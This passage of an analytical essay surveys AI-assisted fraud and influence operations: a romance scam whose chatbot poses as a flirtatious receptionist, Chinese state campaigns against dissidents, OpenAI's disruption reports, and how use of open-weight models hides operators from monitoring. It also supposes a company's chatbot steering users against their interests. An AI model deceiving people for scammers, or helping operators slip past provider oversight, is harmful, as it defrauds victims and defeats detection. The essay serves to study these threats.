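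One romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. It found them through social media ads aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist and sent them to Telegram, where human scammers using ChatGPT took over. Daily reports gave each man a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take at the end. OpenAI thinks the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but it relied mainly on the scammers' own messages to ChatGPT, which it couldn't verify.

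An earlier scam that OpenAI stopped was closer to Wendy's case. The scammers targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and first contacted them by replying to their social media posts about golf.

A third group, probably based in China, used ChatGPT to draft tailored emails to American state officials and policy analysts from a supposed consulting firm. In one case it uploaded screenshots of someone's LinkedIn profile so that the email could flatter that person. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone replied, and couldn't tell whether the group had sent the emails.

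The largest operation in the report belonged to Chinese law enforcement. A ChatGPT user connected with it asked the model to edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", which included profiling critics of the government. One of these reports mentioned 300 operators in a single province. The user's unit claimed to have made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments.

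But reach is a poor measure of harm when the target is one person, because the operation can succeed even if only the victim pays attention. The same operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary of a living dissident and to have posed as American immigration officials to frighten another. They also said some dissidents had reduced their activity or given up. OpenAI couldn't confirm all of this, though it found traces of several of the campaigns online.

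A public post's reach seems to depend more on the account's existing audience than on who or what wrote it. OpenAI traced six tweets to one batch that a Russia-linked user had generated with a single prompt. One, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57 views.

OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread. In an early report in 2024, it rated none above Category 2, according to The Decoder. In its February 2026 report, it placed three operations in Categories 3 and 4, and in October it gave its first Category 5 rating to a Russian operation in Latin America, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). An Iranian operation in the same report placed almost 100 articles under false names.

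The Russian case is weak evidence of rapid progress by AI propagandists. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that human employees seem to have produced much of the published work of the operators' fake research centre, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians.

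OpenAI published two other reports in 2026 on campaigns aimed at wider audiences. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covers accounts probably based in China, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* covers the promotion of a self-described "expert community". All these reports include only operations that OpenAI noticed, so they can't show how many it missed.

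### What downloadable models hide

An AI company can refuse requests and ban accounts only on its own service. It can't see what people do with an *open-weight* (freely downloadable) model on their own computers.

In October 2025 the user from the Chinese operation asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. Other reports mentioned experiments with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI learned of this only because the user kept returning to ChatGPT for help with the reports.

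Many criminals, including the scam workers who relied on ChatGPT, still use services whose providers can monitor them. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and 30 mentioned hiding their location to use it. Managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, though a model running entirely on a gang's own computers wouldn't send data to anyone.

Platforms can still detect an operation that uses open-weight models, because it needs accounts, email domains and ways to receive money. By the Chinese operators' own count, platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days of the start of the Takaichi campaign. Czybik and colleagues point out that the filter that missed their phishing emails could have caught them by looking for the reused sender names.

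Large campaigns also give more people a chance to report them. If each recipient independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a message, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 5,180 recipients will report it, compared with 0.1% if the criminal writes only to Wendy. The risk of detection therefore gives criminals a reason to contact fewer people, even when low prices encourage them to contact many.

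### When a message knows too much

If a stranger emailed Wendy to ask how her father's Parkinson's was progressing, she would probably be more alarmed than pleased. There is some evidence, mostly indirect, that personal details can backfire in this way. In the phishing survey by Francia and colleagues, wrong details made workers suspicious, yet the most detailed emails did best. Those were the only emails that mentioned a colleague, so we can't tell from the survey whether the colleague's name or the amount of detail helped.

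Some of Gressel and colleagues' volunteers became suspicious mainly because their AI partner had broad general knowledge, which is different from personalisation. The five-day chatbot study by Akbulut and colleagues is better evidence. People were at first less willing to take advice from a personalised chatbot, though the chatbot's instructions may have caused this.

Czybik and colleagues surveyed people who had clicked on links in the study's phishing emails. Most of the 19 who completed the survey found the AI-written emails plausible and personal. People who found them creepy had probably deleted them and never saw the survey.

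The results suggest that a detail arouses suspicion when it is wrong or when the sender has no good reason to know it. A skilled manipulator can avoid this by using the profile without revealing it, for instance to decide whom to approach and when.

### Which limits will last

Better and cheaper models will weaken some of these limits by reducing the cost of long conversations and the number of mistakes in profiles. At TU Braunschweig, a security researcher got more than twice as many clicks as the LLMs did with the same information, so the LLMs had plenty of room to improve. If AI-written approaches improved that much and replies rose in proportion, the yield in the example would grow from about 10 people to about 22. As open-weight models improve, AI companies will see less of what criminals do.

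Attention depends more on people. Wendy has limited time each day for strangers, however little it costs to have a model write to her. If 100 gangs adopt the same method, they will compete for that time, and people who have met several false friends may stop answering new ones. Reply rates could then fall even as the messages improve. The final payment also depends on people and institutions, because a bank clerk or a sister can interrupt it without detecting the AI.

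A company whose chatbot people already use faces far fewer of these limits, because its users come back without an invitation. If it had 10,000 regular users and tried to get them to act against their interests, a compliance rate of 1 in 1,000 would be enough to affect 10 people. The fraudster affected the same number with a compliance rate of 46%.
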